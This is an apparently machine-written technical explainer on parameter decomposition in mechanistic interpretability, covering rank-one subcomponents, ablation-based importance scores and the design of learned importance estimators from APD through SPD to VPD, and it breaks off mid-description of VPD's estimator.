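# Learned importance estimators for decomposing neural network weights into subcomponents

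## Background: writing a network's weights as a sum of simple parts

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Each method splits a network's weights, the numbers that training sets, into a sum of simpler parts, and then looks for the few parts that matter on a given input. The network under study is called the target model, and its weights stay fixed throughout. Most methods also train a second network, the importance estimator, to predict which parts the target model needs.

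### What a weight matrix does

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. At each stage, it represents the calculation so far as a list of numbers called an activation vector. A weight matrix W turns one activation vector x into another, Wx. Each entry of Wx is a weighted sum of the entries of x, with weights from one row of W. The network applies simple nonlinear functions between matrix multiplications. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

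Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have their matrices in two types of block. An MLP block has an input matrix, a row of nonlinear units (the neurons) and an output matrix. An attention block moves information between positions in the text through several parallel heads, each with its own slice of the block's query, key, value and output matrices.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so they may not be the best parts to study, even though neurons and attention heads seem the obvious choice. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explores a possible explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works because few features are present at any one time.

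Attention heads are no better than neurons as basic units, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, because one head can take part in several computations and one computation can be spread over several heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), He, Wang and colleagues trained a replacement for attention layers that was built from smaller units, and found that about 25% of those units were spread across more than one of the original heads.

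### Rank-one parts

A rank-one matrix is the outer product of two vectors, U and V: the entry in row i and column j is U_i times V_j. Applied to an input x, it gives (V·x)U. In other words, it measures how much of the direction V the input contains, and outputs that amount of U. V is the read vector and U the write vector. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), write each weight matrix as a sum of such products,

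W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ,

and call each term a subcomponent.

Take the matrix W with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1). One way to split it is:

- A, with read vector (1, 1) and write vector (2, 1), which has rows (2, 2) and (1, 1);
- B, with read vector (1, −1) and write vector (1, 0), which has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0).

Adding A and B entry by entry gives back W. Their outputs on two inputs are as follows.

| Input x | Output of A | Output of B | Output of W |
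|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 × (2, 1) = (8, 4) | 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0) | (10, 4) |
| (2, 2) | 4 × (2, 1) = (8, 4) | 0 × (1, 0) = (0, 0) | (8, 4) |

On (2, 2) the input is perpendicular to B's read vector. B contributes nothing, and deleting it would change nothing.

Other splits of W are just as valid arithmetically. Splitting it by column gives one part with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0) and another with rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). On the input (2, 2), these output (6, 2) and (2, 2), so the network needs both. If most inputs lie along the direction (1, 1), the split into A and B is a shorter description of what the matrix does. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) argues that a matrix usually has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone do not determine which one matches the mechanisms the model uses. Choosing between them requires information about the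 inputs or the rest of the network.

Rank-one parts also take few numbers to store. A 3,072 by 768 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, while a rank-one part of it takes 3,840 numbers. In an attention layer, the matrices of all the heads sit side by side, so one rank-one part can cover every head.

### More parts than the rank

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that sum to it. Singular value decomposition (SVD) always uses that minimum number of parts, and makes the read vectors perpendicular to one another and the write vectors perpendicular to one another. For the W above, the SVD read vectors are roughly (0.92, 0.38) and (−0.38, 0.92). Neither is perpendicular to the input (2, 2), so both parts contribute to the output for that input. SVD depends only on the matrix, not on which inputs actually occur or what later layers do with the outputs.

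SVD's limit on the number of parts is a bigger obstacle. In the smallest version of the toy model of superposition, a network compresses five input features into two dimensions and then recovers them by computing ReLU(MᵀMx + b), where b is a vector of constants. M has two rows and five columns, so its rank is at most 2. Yet Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, argue that the network has five natural mechanisms, one for each column of M. When a single feature is present, its own column maps it into two dimensions and back. The other columns add only small interference terms to the output, which the ReLU removes. SVD can return at most two parts, so it cannot find all five mechanisms.

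Allowing more subcomponents than the rank makes room for such cases, but a method need not use the extra ones. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a language model in which the six matrices of a layer have a combined rank of at most 4,608. They allowed 9,728 subcomponents per layer, but after training no layer had more than 3,709 still in use. Individual matrices may still have exceeded their own rank.

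Some mechanisms need more than one subcomponent. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a two-by-two identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, into the middle of the five-feature toy model. Their method split the matrix into two rank-one parts that the network needed on almost every input. Neither part means much alone, and many other pairs would have worked equally well. Together they form one component, which is a group of subcomponents, possibly from several matrices, that work as a single mechanism. A separate clustering step finds these groups.

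### Removing parts and comparing outputs

Ablating a subcomponent means scaling it down, partly or all the way to zero, during a forward pass (one run of the network on one input). The matrix becomes Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ, where each factor m_c is between 0 and 1. In the example, halving B changes the output on (3, 1) from (10, 4) to (9, 4), but the output on (2, 2) stays at (8, 4) whatever the factor for B.

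Whether a subcomponent can be removed on an input depends on how its removal affects the network's final output. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives the first entry of Wx plus a constant of −12. On (3, 1), the neuron's input is −2 with B and −4 without it, and ReLU turns both into zero. If nothing else depends on that entry, B is removable on (3, 1) as well, even though its own output there is (2, 0). The ablation tests therefore run the rest of the network rather than stopping at the matrix's output.

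A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The usual measure of the gap between two such outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P holds the target model's probabilities and Q those of the ablated model, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ_i P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i)).

The KL divergence between the target model's output distribution and the ablated model's is zero only when the two are identical. Suppose the target model gives "basketball" a probability of 0.8 and "golf" 0.2. The divergence is about 0.19 if the ablated model gives each word 0.5, and about 0.83 if it gives "basketball" 0.2 and "golf" 0.8. For toy models that output plain numbers, researchers use the mean squared error instead.

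### Adding up to the original weights

A decomposition is parameter-faithful if its parts sum to the target model's weights. Braun and colleagues stress that this is stricter than matching the model's behaviour. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights changes the network's weights but not its outputs. Parts that sum to the altered weights would therefore not be a parameter-faithful decomposition of the original network.

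The 2025 methods approach this property by penalising the squared difference between the weights and the sum of the parts, which leaves a small error. Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), the method of the 2026 language-model paper, closes the gap with a delta component for each matrix:

Δ = W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ.

If the learned subcomponents of the example summed to a matrix with rows (2.9, 1.0) and (1.0, 1.1), Δ would have rows (0.1, 0) and (0, −0.1). Including Δ makes the sum exact by construction. This exactness would mean little if Δ could hold computation the network relies on, so VPD treats Δ as unneeded on every input. Training pushes the model to work with Δ partly or fully removed, and a further penalty keeps Δ small.

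### Four properties of a good decomposition

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues ask for parts with four properties:

- they sum to the target model's weights;
- the model needs as few of them as possible on any one input;
- removing the unneeded ones, in any combination and to any degree, leaves the output unchanged;
- each part is as simple as possible.

Each requirement rules out a trivial decomposition. Without simplicity, the whole target model could count as one large part. If the number of parts per input did not matter, a neuron-by-neuron description would be acceptable, since it is perfectly accurate, even though it is long and its units mix unrelated functions.

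The requirement about combinations, which the VPD paper calls mechanistic faithfulness, is the least obvious. Two parts might push the output equally hard in opposite directions. Deleting both then changes nothing, but deleting only one makes the output wrong. A test that only removed them together would class both as unneeded, whereas under mechanistic faithfulness both count as needed.

The requirements also conflict, because a decomposition that uses fewer parts per input will often reproduce the output less well. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues put a weight on each property and look for the set of parts with the lowest total loss. So the result depends on the researchers' settings as well as on the target model.

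This approach assumes that the target model is modular, meaning that it uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. They contend that although the storage may involve many neurons in several layers, a single direction in the space of all the weights carries the fact, and removing that direction should do no harm on inputs that don't require it. The VPD paper assumes modularity because a network without it could not be split into separate working parts. It adds that one must first accept, as a philosophical premise, that networks beyond toy size have such mechanisms.

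### The importance estimator

Which subcomponents the model needs depends on the input, so the methods must identify the ones in use each time. From SPD onwards, they do this with an importance estimator, which the papers call the causal importance function. For each input, or each token of a text, it gives every subcomponent a score from 0 to 1 that sets how far the subcomponent may be scaled down, from not at all at 1 to completely at 0. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a lay account from the company behind VPD, uses the example of weights that encode the capital of France. A good estimator would score the matching subcomponents high on a prompt that requires the fact and near 0 on one that does not. Because the estimator and the subcomponents are learned together, it is hard to tell whether a poor score comes from a bad prediction or from a subcomponent that does not correspond to any real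 mechanism.

### The methods and the models they have handled

- January 2025: Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), by Braun and colleagues at Apollo Research. APD has no trained estimator. It ranks parts by a gradient-based estimate of their influence and keeps a preset number. Each part is as large as the whole target model, which makes the method expensive. Its targets were toy models, the largest of them networks with 50 neurons that compute 100 functions and have about 100,000 decomposed weights.
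- June 2025: SPD, by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, which introduced rank-one subcomponents and the trained estimator. It handled the same toy models and some harder ones, including a three-layer network with 51 neurons that computes 102 functions.
- November 2025: an extension of SPD to transformers, by Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They decomposed a two-layer toy transformer with one attention head per layer. They also applied the method to GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million parameters, but only over two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and one about Tiger Woods.
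- May 2026: VPD, by Bushnaq, Braun and six colleagues; four of the eight authors were at Goodfire. The target was a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the table that turns tokens into vectors. VPD decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices over general text.

In September 2026 Cao and colleagues applied a related method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), to larger models. They decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and single matrices of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They also ran VPD on one matrix from each model. To test the parts from both methods, they gave a language model four texts on which a part was active and one on which a different part was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. VPD's parts scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, 0.20 on Gemma and 0.22 on Qwen, while ASPD's scored 0.57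 to 0.68.

These figures give some reason to doubt that VPD works well at scale, but the evidence is limited. They come from the developers of a competing method and cover only one matrix per model. The test measures how coherent a part's inputs look to a reader, and ASPD leaves out the losses that VPD uses to make its parts add up to the weights and withstand ablation.

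## Defining importance, and why it is learned

Researchers need to define a correct importance score before they can train or test an estimator. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues define a subcomponent's causal importance on an input as how far one can scale it down without changing the model's output. VPD uses the same definition.

### A limit on ablation

An importance score g is a lower limit on the mask m, the factor that multiplies the subcomponent in an ablated forward pass. The mask may take any value from g to 1. That range has length 1 − g, so the point a fraction r of the way along it is

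m = g + (1 − g)r.

The source, r, also ranges from 0 to 1. At r = 0, the mask equals g, the deepest ablation possible for that score. At r = 1, the mask equals 1 and the subcomponent stays intact.

Suppose a subcomponent adds 10 to a total that is otherwise zero, and later layers respond only to whether the total is at least 2. Multiplying its contribution by 0.2 leaves a total of 2, and any smaller multiplier changes the output, so g = 0.2. With a source of 0.5, the mask is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the subcomponent adds 6. The output depends entirely on this subcomponent, but its score is low because a fifth of its contribution is enough to produce the same output. The score therefore doesn't measure a subcomponent's share of the credit for the output.

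Every subcomponent has its own score and its own source, and in a language model it has separate ones at each token. Let r now stand for the whole list of sources, and W′(x, r) for the weights after applying the resulting masks on input x. The scores on x are acceptable if

f(x | W′(x, r)) ≈ f(x | W) for every r,

where f(x | W) is the network's output on x with weights W. This condition is mechanistic faithfulness written as a formula. In VPD it also covers the delta component.

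The condition rules out only scores that are too low. Setting every score to 1 would meet it, because no mask could vary and the output could not change. SPD and VPD therefore add a penalty that pushes all scores toward 0, aiming for the lowest scores that still meet the condition.

More subcomponents count as important when researchers accept less change in the output. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues note that their estimator mostly sorts subcomponents into two groups, important and unimportant, although real subcomponents affect the output to many different degrees. They suggest that a future estimator could predict the level of detail at which each subcomponent becomes necessary. One decomposition could then supply both short, rough descriptions of a forward pass and longer, more accurate ones.

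### Parts that cancel

A test that uses less compute would run the network once per input with all the unimportant parts removed together, but it misses parts that cancel. For example, if an output is 5, and part A contributes +1 to it and part B contributes −1, removing both leaves the output at 5.

| Mask of A | Mask of B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 |
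| 0 | 1 | 4 |

The test that takes less compute would allow both parts to score 0. The full condition requires both to score 1, because if either scored below 1, its mask could fall while the other's stayed at 1. If the researchers accepted an error of 0.1, both scores could be as low as 0.9.

One could object that A and B together do nothing on this input, so they don't belong in an explanation of it. The objection has some force when A and B are parts of one mechanism. If a single mask scaled both, the output would stay at 5 and the combined component could have a score of 0. VPD scores subcomponents before grouping them, so it would count both as important. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test stricter than necessary, and say it is unclear whether the extra strictness causes substantial problems.

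### A lookup table that passes the weaker test

The stronger reason for the full condition is that the test that takes less compute accepts decompositions unrelated to how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues construct one in the VPD paper. It has a separate made-up part for every training example, whose weights, used alone, give exactly the target model's output on that example. Each of these parts has a score of 1 on its own example and 0 on all others. One last part equals the target model's weights minus the sum of all the others, and has a score of 0 everywhere.

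This decomposition amounts to a table of memorised answers. Anyone could build it from the target model's inputs and outputs without looking inside the model, and it does not explain how the model handles a new input. It still seems excellent because its parts sum to the target model's weights, each training example needs only one part, and the output is exact when all the others are removed.

A network with a single weight shows how the full condition rules this out. Suppose the network multiplies its input by 2 and has three nonzero training inputs. Each made-up part must then be a weight of 2, and the last part must be 2 − 6 = −4. On the first training input, only part 1 has a score of 1, so the condition allows any combination of the others:

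- part 1 alone gives a weight of 2, which is correct;
- all four parts together also give 2;
- parts 1 and 2 give 4, which doubles the output;
- part 1 and the last part give −2, which reverses the sign of the output.

The cheaper test checks only the first combination. The last two violate the full condition, so the scores of 0 were wrong.

Braun and colleagues had already made a similar argument in the APD paper. Their made-up parts are expert networks, each trained for one of the target model's tasks, and a final part again supplies whatever is missing from the sum. They concluded that one must be able to ablate inactive parts partially and in any combination. VPD's delta component also supplies what is missing from the sum, so one must be able to ablate it in the same way.

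### Combining explanations of single inputs

The full condition also lets researchers build an account of a whole network out of accounts of single inputs. Suppose a set of parts S₁ explains the output on input x₁, and a set S₂ explains the output on x₂. Now keep every part that is in either set and remove the rest. On x₁, this leaves all of S₁ intact. The additional parts from S₂ have scores below 1 on x₁, and keeping them whole is one of the options the condition permits. The output on x₁ should therefore stay the same, and by the same reasoning so should the output on x₂:

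f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂).

With the lookup table this fails at once. Parts 1 and 2 each explain one input, but together they double the output on both.

The argument works for any number of inputs. Since the condition covers every combination, the error on each input should stay within the same tolerance however many other explanations one adds. In principle, researchers could begin by explaining single prompts, combine those explanations into an account of a narrow skill such as closing brackets, and then extend that account to the whole model.

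In practice, no one has met the condition for every r. Bushnaq and colleagues say it remains unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for combining explanations, mainly because nobody knows how much robustness that requires.

Demanding complete robustness could also be a mistake. Mechanisms that are idle on an input may still add a little noise to the output, and an adversary can choose ablations so that this noise adds up instead of cancelling. Suppose 1,000 idle parts each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Removing about half of the parts at random would typically move the output by about 0.16, but removing only the 500 that push it down would raise it by 5. Under a strict robustness requirement, some of these parts would count as important, and a short, sensible explanation would become long.

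Bushnaq and colleagues have no full answer to this. They propose requiring robustness to the ablations researchers are likely to perform when they study or edit a model, on the inputs they are likely to use. This is reasonable for practical work, but it weakens the guarantee, because an explanation that holds under the expected ablations may fail under others.

### When the network repairs itself

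The two parts of the cancelling pair can be removed together but not individually. Conversely, a network may keep its output after losing either of two parts, but not after losing both. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues mention self-repair as a possible cause, and warn that in that case a subcomponent may be causally important for an output that does not causally depend on it.

Suppose part A adds 1 to a total, and a later part B makes up whatever A fails to add. With both parts intact, A adds 1 and B adds nothing. If either part is removed, the other still adds 1, so the total falls to 0 only when both are removed. The condition therefore rules out giving both a low score, and at least one of them needs a score of 1. If that is A, then A is important by definition, although removing A alone does not change the total.

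The condition does not determine which of the two should have the high score. Giving B a score of 1 and A a score of 0 also satisfies it, because B compensates whenever A's mask is lowered. An estimator could therefore score the backup as important and the part used in the normal run as unimportant. Better training against the same condition would not remove this ambiguity, because it comes from the definition itself.

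Self-repair occurs in real language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters on prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They measured each layer's importance both by its direct contribution to the score of the model's top answer and by the change in that score when they replaced the layer's output with its output from other prompts.

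They expected the replacement to do at least as much damage as the loss of the direct contribution, since it could also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers it did less. In the examples they show, a later attention layer partly made up for the ablated layer by increasing its contribution. The developers had trained the model without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, so the model's ability to compensate did not come from practice with missing units.

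Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families and sizes when they ablated single attention heads on general text. The repair was incomplete and varied widely between prompts, sometimes overshooting the head's original effect. One cause was that removing a head changes the scaling factor in the final normalisation step, which rescales the activations just before the output.

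Both studies ablated whole layers or heads by intervening on activations, whereas SPD and VPD scale down rank-one pieces of the weights. The studies show that the effect of removing a part can understate what that part did, but not how often self-repair distorts the scores of subcomponents.

### Estimating importance from gradients

Even with a clear definition, computing the scores directly is infeasible, so every practical method needs a shortcut. VPD's target model has 38,912 subcomponents and handles up to 512 tokens at a time, so a full-length text involves about 20 million masks, one per subcomponent per token. Each mask can take any value in its range, and the condition applies to every combination of those values.

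APD's shortcut is the gradient, which gives the rate at which an output changes as each weight changes. For every input, Braun and colleagues estimate the influence of part c as

A_c(x) = √[(1/d) Σ_o (Σ_i (∂f_o/∂θ_i) P_{c,i})²],

where θ_i is a weight of the target model, P_{c,i} is the share of that weight belonging to part c, and f_o is one of the model's d outputs. The inner sum predicts how much output o would change if part c were removed, assuming that the output responds in a straight line. Squaring, averaging over the outputs and taking the root turns these predictions into one positive number.

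APD then runs the network using the sum of the k parts with the largest values. Training adjusts these parts so that the reduced network matches the target model's output, while a simplicity penalty discourages parts that have high rank or span many layers.

The gradient estimate is right for the cancelling pair, because A and B each have an influence of 1. It goes wrong when the response is not linear. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and its score for the first is 10 higher than for the second, entirely because of one part. The head then gives the first token 99.995% of its attention. The response is almost flat there, so the gradient predicts that removing the part would lower this figure by about 0.05 percentage points, when it would actually fall to 50%. Braun and colleagues name saturated attention like this as a case where their estimate would be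 inaccurate.

The APD paper states the all-combinations condition as a goal, but each training step tests only one combination, in which every unselected part is removed. Braun and colleagues checked other combinations afterwards, on a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. They removed half of the parts at random while sparing those that matched the features present in the input. For most parts the error rose only slightly, but it was sometimes high because some parts also computed part of a second function.

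### Choosing how many parts to keep

The preset number k caused APD more trouble in practice. In the 100-function network, each input feature is present 1% of the time, so an input has one feature on average, but some have none and others have several. Braun and colleagues therefore fix k as the average number of active parts per input over a batch of 256 inputs. At k = 1.28, about 328 parts are active per batch, while a batch has 256 features on average. The extra parts are useful when a batch has more features than average, but most batches don't need them all, and the method used the surplus to spread some functions over several parts. When Braun and colleagues allowed only one part per input, the error was large for a fair number of features.

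At k = 1, fewer functions were spread out in this way, but more parts combined two whole functions. Neither setting gave one clean part per function, even though the researchers had designed the task and knew how many features to expect, which they would not know for a language model. Braun and colleagues report that APD often needed extensive tuning, though less so on their larger toy models.

APD's parts also came out too small. In the toy model of superposition with five features, the relevant column of each part averaged 0.893 times the length of the matching column in the target model. With forty features, the ratio was 0.935. SPD's columns were within about 1% of the true length. APD's shrinkage is weak evidence against using gradients, because Braun and colleagues suspected that it came from a conflict between matching the output and keeping parts simple. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq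 and colleagues likewise blame APD's simplicity penalty, which acts directly on the size of the parts, whereas SPD's penalty acts on the scores. For the 100-function network, Braun and colleagues attribute much of the shrinkage to the surplus places that k created.

For a single input, APD ranks the parts and either keeps or drops each one. It does not measure how far one could scale a part down. Because the k places are shared across a batch, whether APD keeps a part on one input can depend on the other inputs in the batch.

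### Decomposing the gradients themselves

Another approach decomposes gradients. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) compares the network's output on each input with its output on another, randomly chosen input. It then computes how the difference between the two outputs would change with each weight. The result is one gradient per input, with one entry for every weight.

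The method then learns a set of directions in weight space, so that a few of them can approximately rebuild each list. One learned map turns each list into one number per direction. The method keeps the largest 10% of these numbers across the batch, and a second map rebuilds the lists from them. A direction's importance for an input is the size of its number, averaged over many comparison inputs.

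The directions matched the known mechanisms in several toy models. One network had learned to square each of its five inputs, and shifting its weights along a single direction mainly changed the matching output. Only large shifts disturbed the other outputs. This is evidence that gradients can remain informative some distance from the original weights.

The rebuilt gradients were less accurate. Chrisman and colleagues report an error of 6.4% in their best toy case, but 32% in the squaring network and 40% for an attention block of a small language model. The preset 10% explains some of the error. With five directions, it allows only half a direction per input on average, which they say is probably too low for that network.

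These scores vary with the input, but they measure how sensitive the output is to a small change, whereas importance in SPD's sense concerns removal all the way to zero. The directions also cannot serve as subcomponents, because the method does not require them to sum to the network's weights. It fixes each direction's length at 1 and leaves its sign arbitrary, so there is no set amount of a direction to remove.

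### Masks trained for a whole task

One can also avoid the gradient approximation by running the ablated network itself. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, choose a task, freeze the network's weights, and train a mask that keeps or removes each weight. Every weight starts with a 0.9 probability of being kept. Training draws random masks from these probabilities, runs the masked network on the task, and adjusts the probabilities to improve the network's answers, while a penalty favours removal. At the end, weights with a probability above 0.5 are kept.

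The masks are all-or-nothing because fractional masks could rescale the weights and make the network compute something new. SPD can use fractional masks because its estimator sets only the range from which mask values are drawn. The network's output must stay about the same across that range, so the method cannot rely on one particular scaling of the weights.

Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, then trained a mask on the first pair only. With this mask, an LSTM, a network that processes its input in steps, still scored 100% on the first pair but only 1% on the second. When they reversed the mask, removing only the weights it had kept, the LSTM scored 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second. The network had learned the same operation twice, in almost entirely separate weights.

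Masking weights gives direct causal evidence that gradients cannot, but only about the task as a whole. If the task is addition, for example, the same mask applies to every sum, so it cannot show whether different sums use different weights. Someone also has to choose the task in advance. And because the mask acts on individual weights, it cannot separate two mechanisms that share a weight.

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues also argue, without measuring it, that such masks are very unlikely to survive ablations chosen to cause harm, such as removing the discarded weights only partway. This is plausible, since the final mask represents one combination of ablations and reversing it tests only one more.

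### Predicting the scores

One could also train a separate mask for each input. Braun and colleagues suggested learning such masks during training as a possible remedy for APD's unreliable gradients. This would give scores for single inputs based on real ablations, but each new input would need its own optimisation.

The importance estimator spreads that computation over many inputs. It uses activations from a normal run of the target model to predict all the scores at once. Training then ablates each subcomponent within the range its score allows and compares the output with that of the normal run. SPD chooses the ablation amounts at random, and VPD also searches for the most damaging ones. If the output changes, training raises the scores that allowed the change or adjusts the subcomponents. Once trained, the estimator can score new text without more ablations.

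The number of important parts can also differ from one input to the next, so there is no k to choose. Researchers still have to choose how heavily to penalise high scores, but in the SPD paper Bushnaq and colleagues describe this setting as much more forgiving than k. They also point out that APD corrects only the parts it selects, so a part it wrongly leaves out gets no correction on that input. In SPD, even a subcomponent with a score of 0 usually stays partly switched on, so training can still adjust it.

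The drawback of learning importance scores is that they are predictions. Training covers only a tiny fraction of the permitted ablations, and researchers can check the scores for a new input only by running the ablations themselves.

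## Choosing the estimator's inputs and architecture

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say that their method should in theory work with any function that predicts importance scores. The choice still matters, because an estimator must give the same score whenever it receives the same inputs. If the correct scores differ between two such cases, at least one prediction is wrong. SPD's estimator bases each score on a single number, while VPD's uses activations from the whole model and text.

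### One small network per subcomponent

SPD gives every subcomponent its own scoring network. The network's only input is the subcomponent's inner activation,

h = V·a,

where a is the activation vector entering the matrix and V is the read vector. This is the number by which the subcomponent multiplies its write vector. The score is

g = σ_H(Σ_k q_k GELU(p_k h + b_k) + b₀).

Hidden unit k has input weight p_k, bias b_k and output weight q_k, and b₀ is a final constant. GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and σ_H keeps the result between 0 and 1.

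Most of the toy models used 16 hidden units per network, which gives each network 49 parameters: 16 input weights, 16 biases, 16 output weights and the final constant. For the three-layer toy model, Bushnaq and colleagues used 128 hidden units, which gives 385 parameters.

This design was chosen because it is simple and takes little compute to train compared with the subcomponents. For the network with 50 neurons, a subcomponent of the input matrix has 1,050 numbers. In the five-feature toy model of superposition, however, a subcomponent has only seven, so the scoring network is seven times larger than the subcomponent it scores.

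A function of one number is easy to inspect because one can plot the score against h and see, for example, that it stays at 0 while h is near zero and rises to 1 once a feature is present. In these toy models, the inner activation usually shows directly whether a feature is present, which helps explain why such a simple estimator was enough.

### When the inner activation is not enough

This design fails on the small matrix from the background section. Part B has the read vector (1, −1), and the first entry of the matrix's output, minus 12, goes only to a ReLU neuron.

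| Input | Inner activation of B | Neuron's output with B | Neuron's output without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 3) | 2 | 6 | 4 |

B can be removed on the first input, (3, 1), but not on the second. Its inner activation is 2 on both, so SPD's estimator must give B the same score each time. Only a score of 1 keeps the output correct in both cases, but that score wrongly marks B as important on (3, 1).

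A network that received both inner activations from the same matrix could distinguish these two inputs, because part A's inner activation is 4 on the first and 8 on the second. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest this as a possible extension, and they expect that models beyond their toy examples will need more expressive estimators.

Another option is to give each scoring network the whole activation vector a. Christensen and Smith used this "vector" version on GPT-2 small, with 64 hidden units per network. For a matrix that takes 768 inputs, a network with one hidden layer of 64 units has 49,281 parameters, compared with 1,536 for a rank-one part of a 768 by 768 matrix.

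### Adding attention across tokens

The vector version still scores each token separately. Christensen and Smith point out that in the text "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", separate networks must give both occurrences of "bank" the same score if their activations are the same. But the second "bank" is probably more important than the first when the model processes "manager".

Their solution is a small attention layer that runs before the scoring networks. It has one head and works on the inputs to one matrix at a time. For token n, it computes

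x̄_n = [Σ_j α_nj v_j | x_n],

where x_n is the token's activation vector with a learned position code added, v_j is a vector computed from token j, and the bar means that the two lists of numbers are joined end to end. The weights α_nj say how much token n draws on token j. They depend on how well a query from token n matches a key from token j, plus a learned adjustment for the distance between them. Each subcomponent's own network then computes its score from the joined list:

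g_c,n = σ_H(γ_c(x̄_n)).

Christensen and Smith's published algorithm has no causal mask, the rule that stops a token from drawing on later tokens. Their example only works without one, because "manager" comes after both occurrences of "bank".

The example works best near the start of a model. After the first attention block, the activations at each "bank" contain some information about the words before it, so a vector network might distinguish them. Christensen and Smith also note that absolute position codes in the target model can make the two slightly different from the start. But in an ordinary language model, the activations at neither "bank" can contain information about "manager", so the attention layer supplies information that the vector network lacks.

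The extra layer slows training on long texts. On their toy induction task, Christensen and Smith measured the following speeds, in training steps per second:

| Estimator input | 64 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Inner activation | 12 | 9 |
| Whole activation vector | 13 | 10 |
| Attention, standard code | 10 | 2 |
| Attention, optimised code | 10 | 6 |

This comparison covers speed, not the accuracy of the scores. The attention version recovered the expected circuit in the toy induction model but was not used on GPT-2 small, so its value on a real language model is still unknown.

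### Why a score can depend on later layers

Both designs so far score a subcomponent using the inputs to its own matrix. But its importance depends on how it affects the model's final output, and later layers can cancel or suppress what it does.

Suppose a neuron in layer 3 computes ReLU(c + s) at some token. A subcomponent in layer 1 contributes c, which is 3 with the subcomponent and 0 without it, and attention in layer 2 contributes s from other tokens in the text. If s is −10, the neuron outputs 0 with or without the subcomponent. If s is 2, it outputs 5 with the subcomponent and 2 without it. The activations entering the layer-1 matrix at that token can be the same in both cases.

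In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues warn that importance scores computed layer by layer may mark some subcomponents as active when they need not be. They suggest estimators that use information from the whole network.

Giving the estimator the activations from every layer, after the target model's normal run has finished, is simpler than giving it only the activations entering the first layer. In principle, those first-layer inputs at every token determine the rest of the run, but an estimator that received only these would have to reproduce the target model's intermediate layers to compute s.

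### Why a score can depend on later tokens

A subcomponent's mask at one token can also affect the model's predictions at later tokens, because those tokens draw on earlier ones through attention. Consider two texts:

- "Anna gave Ben the book, so Ben thanked"
- "Anna gave Ben the book, so Ben read"

Suppose one subcomponent of a value matrix carries the name from "Anna" to the position where the model predicts it. After "thanked", the model is likely to predict "Anna", so the subcomponent is important at the first token. After "read", the name may not affect the model's prediction.

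The target model has a causal mask, so its activations at "Anna" are identical in both texts at every layer. Giving the estimator all the layers at that token does not help. The estimator also needs information from later tokens, which is why VPD's estimator has no causal mask.

The dependence on later tokens applies to almost every matrix in the target model. The exceptions are the last layer's query, attention output and MLP matrices, whose masks affect only the prediction at their own token. The last layer's keys and values can still affect later predictions.

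A token's score therefore depends on the text it appears in, and adding more text can change the score. Researchers who want scores while a model is writing may have to recompute them for earlier tokens each time the model adds a new token.

### VPD's shared transformer

VPD replaces the separate scoring networks with a single transformer for the whole target model. At each token, Bushnaq and colleagues collect the activation vectors that enter all 24 decomposed matrices. They normalise each vector separately and join the results into one list:

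φ_t = [norm(a¹_t) | norm(a²_t) | … | norm(a²⁴_t)].

In each layer of the target model, five matrices take 768 inputs each and the MLP output matrix takes 3,072, for a total of 6,912. Four layers have 27,648 inputs. The query, key and value matrices in a layer all receive the same vector, so counting it once per layer leaves 21,504.

The estimator then processes the list in three stages:

1. A linear map compresses the 27,648 numbers at each token to 2,048: z⁰_t = W_in φ_t + b_in.
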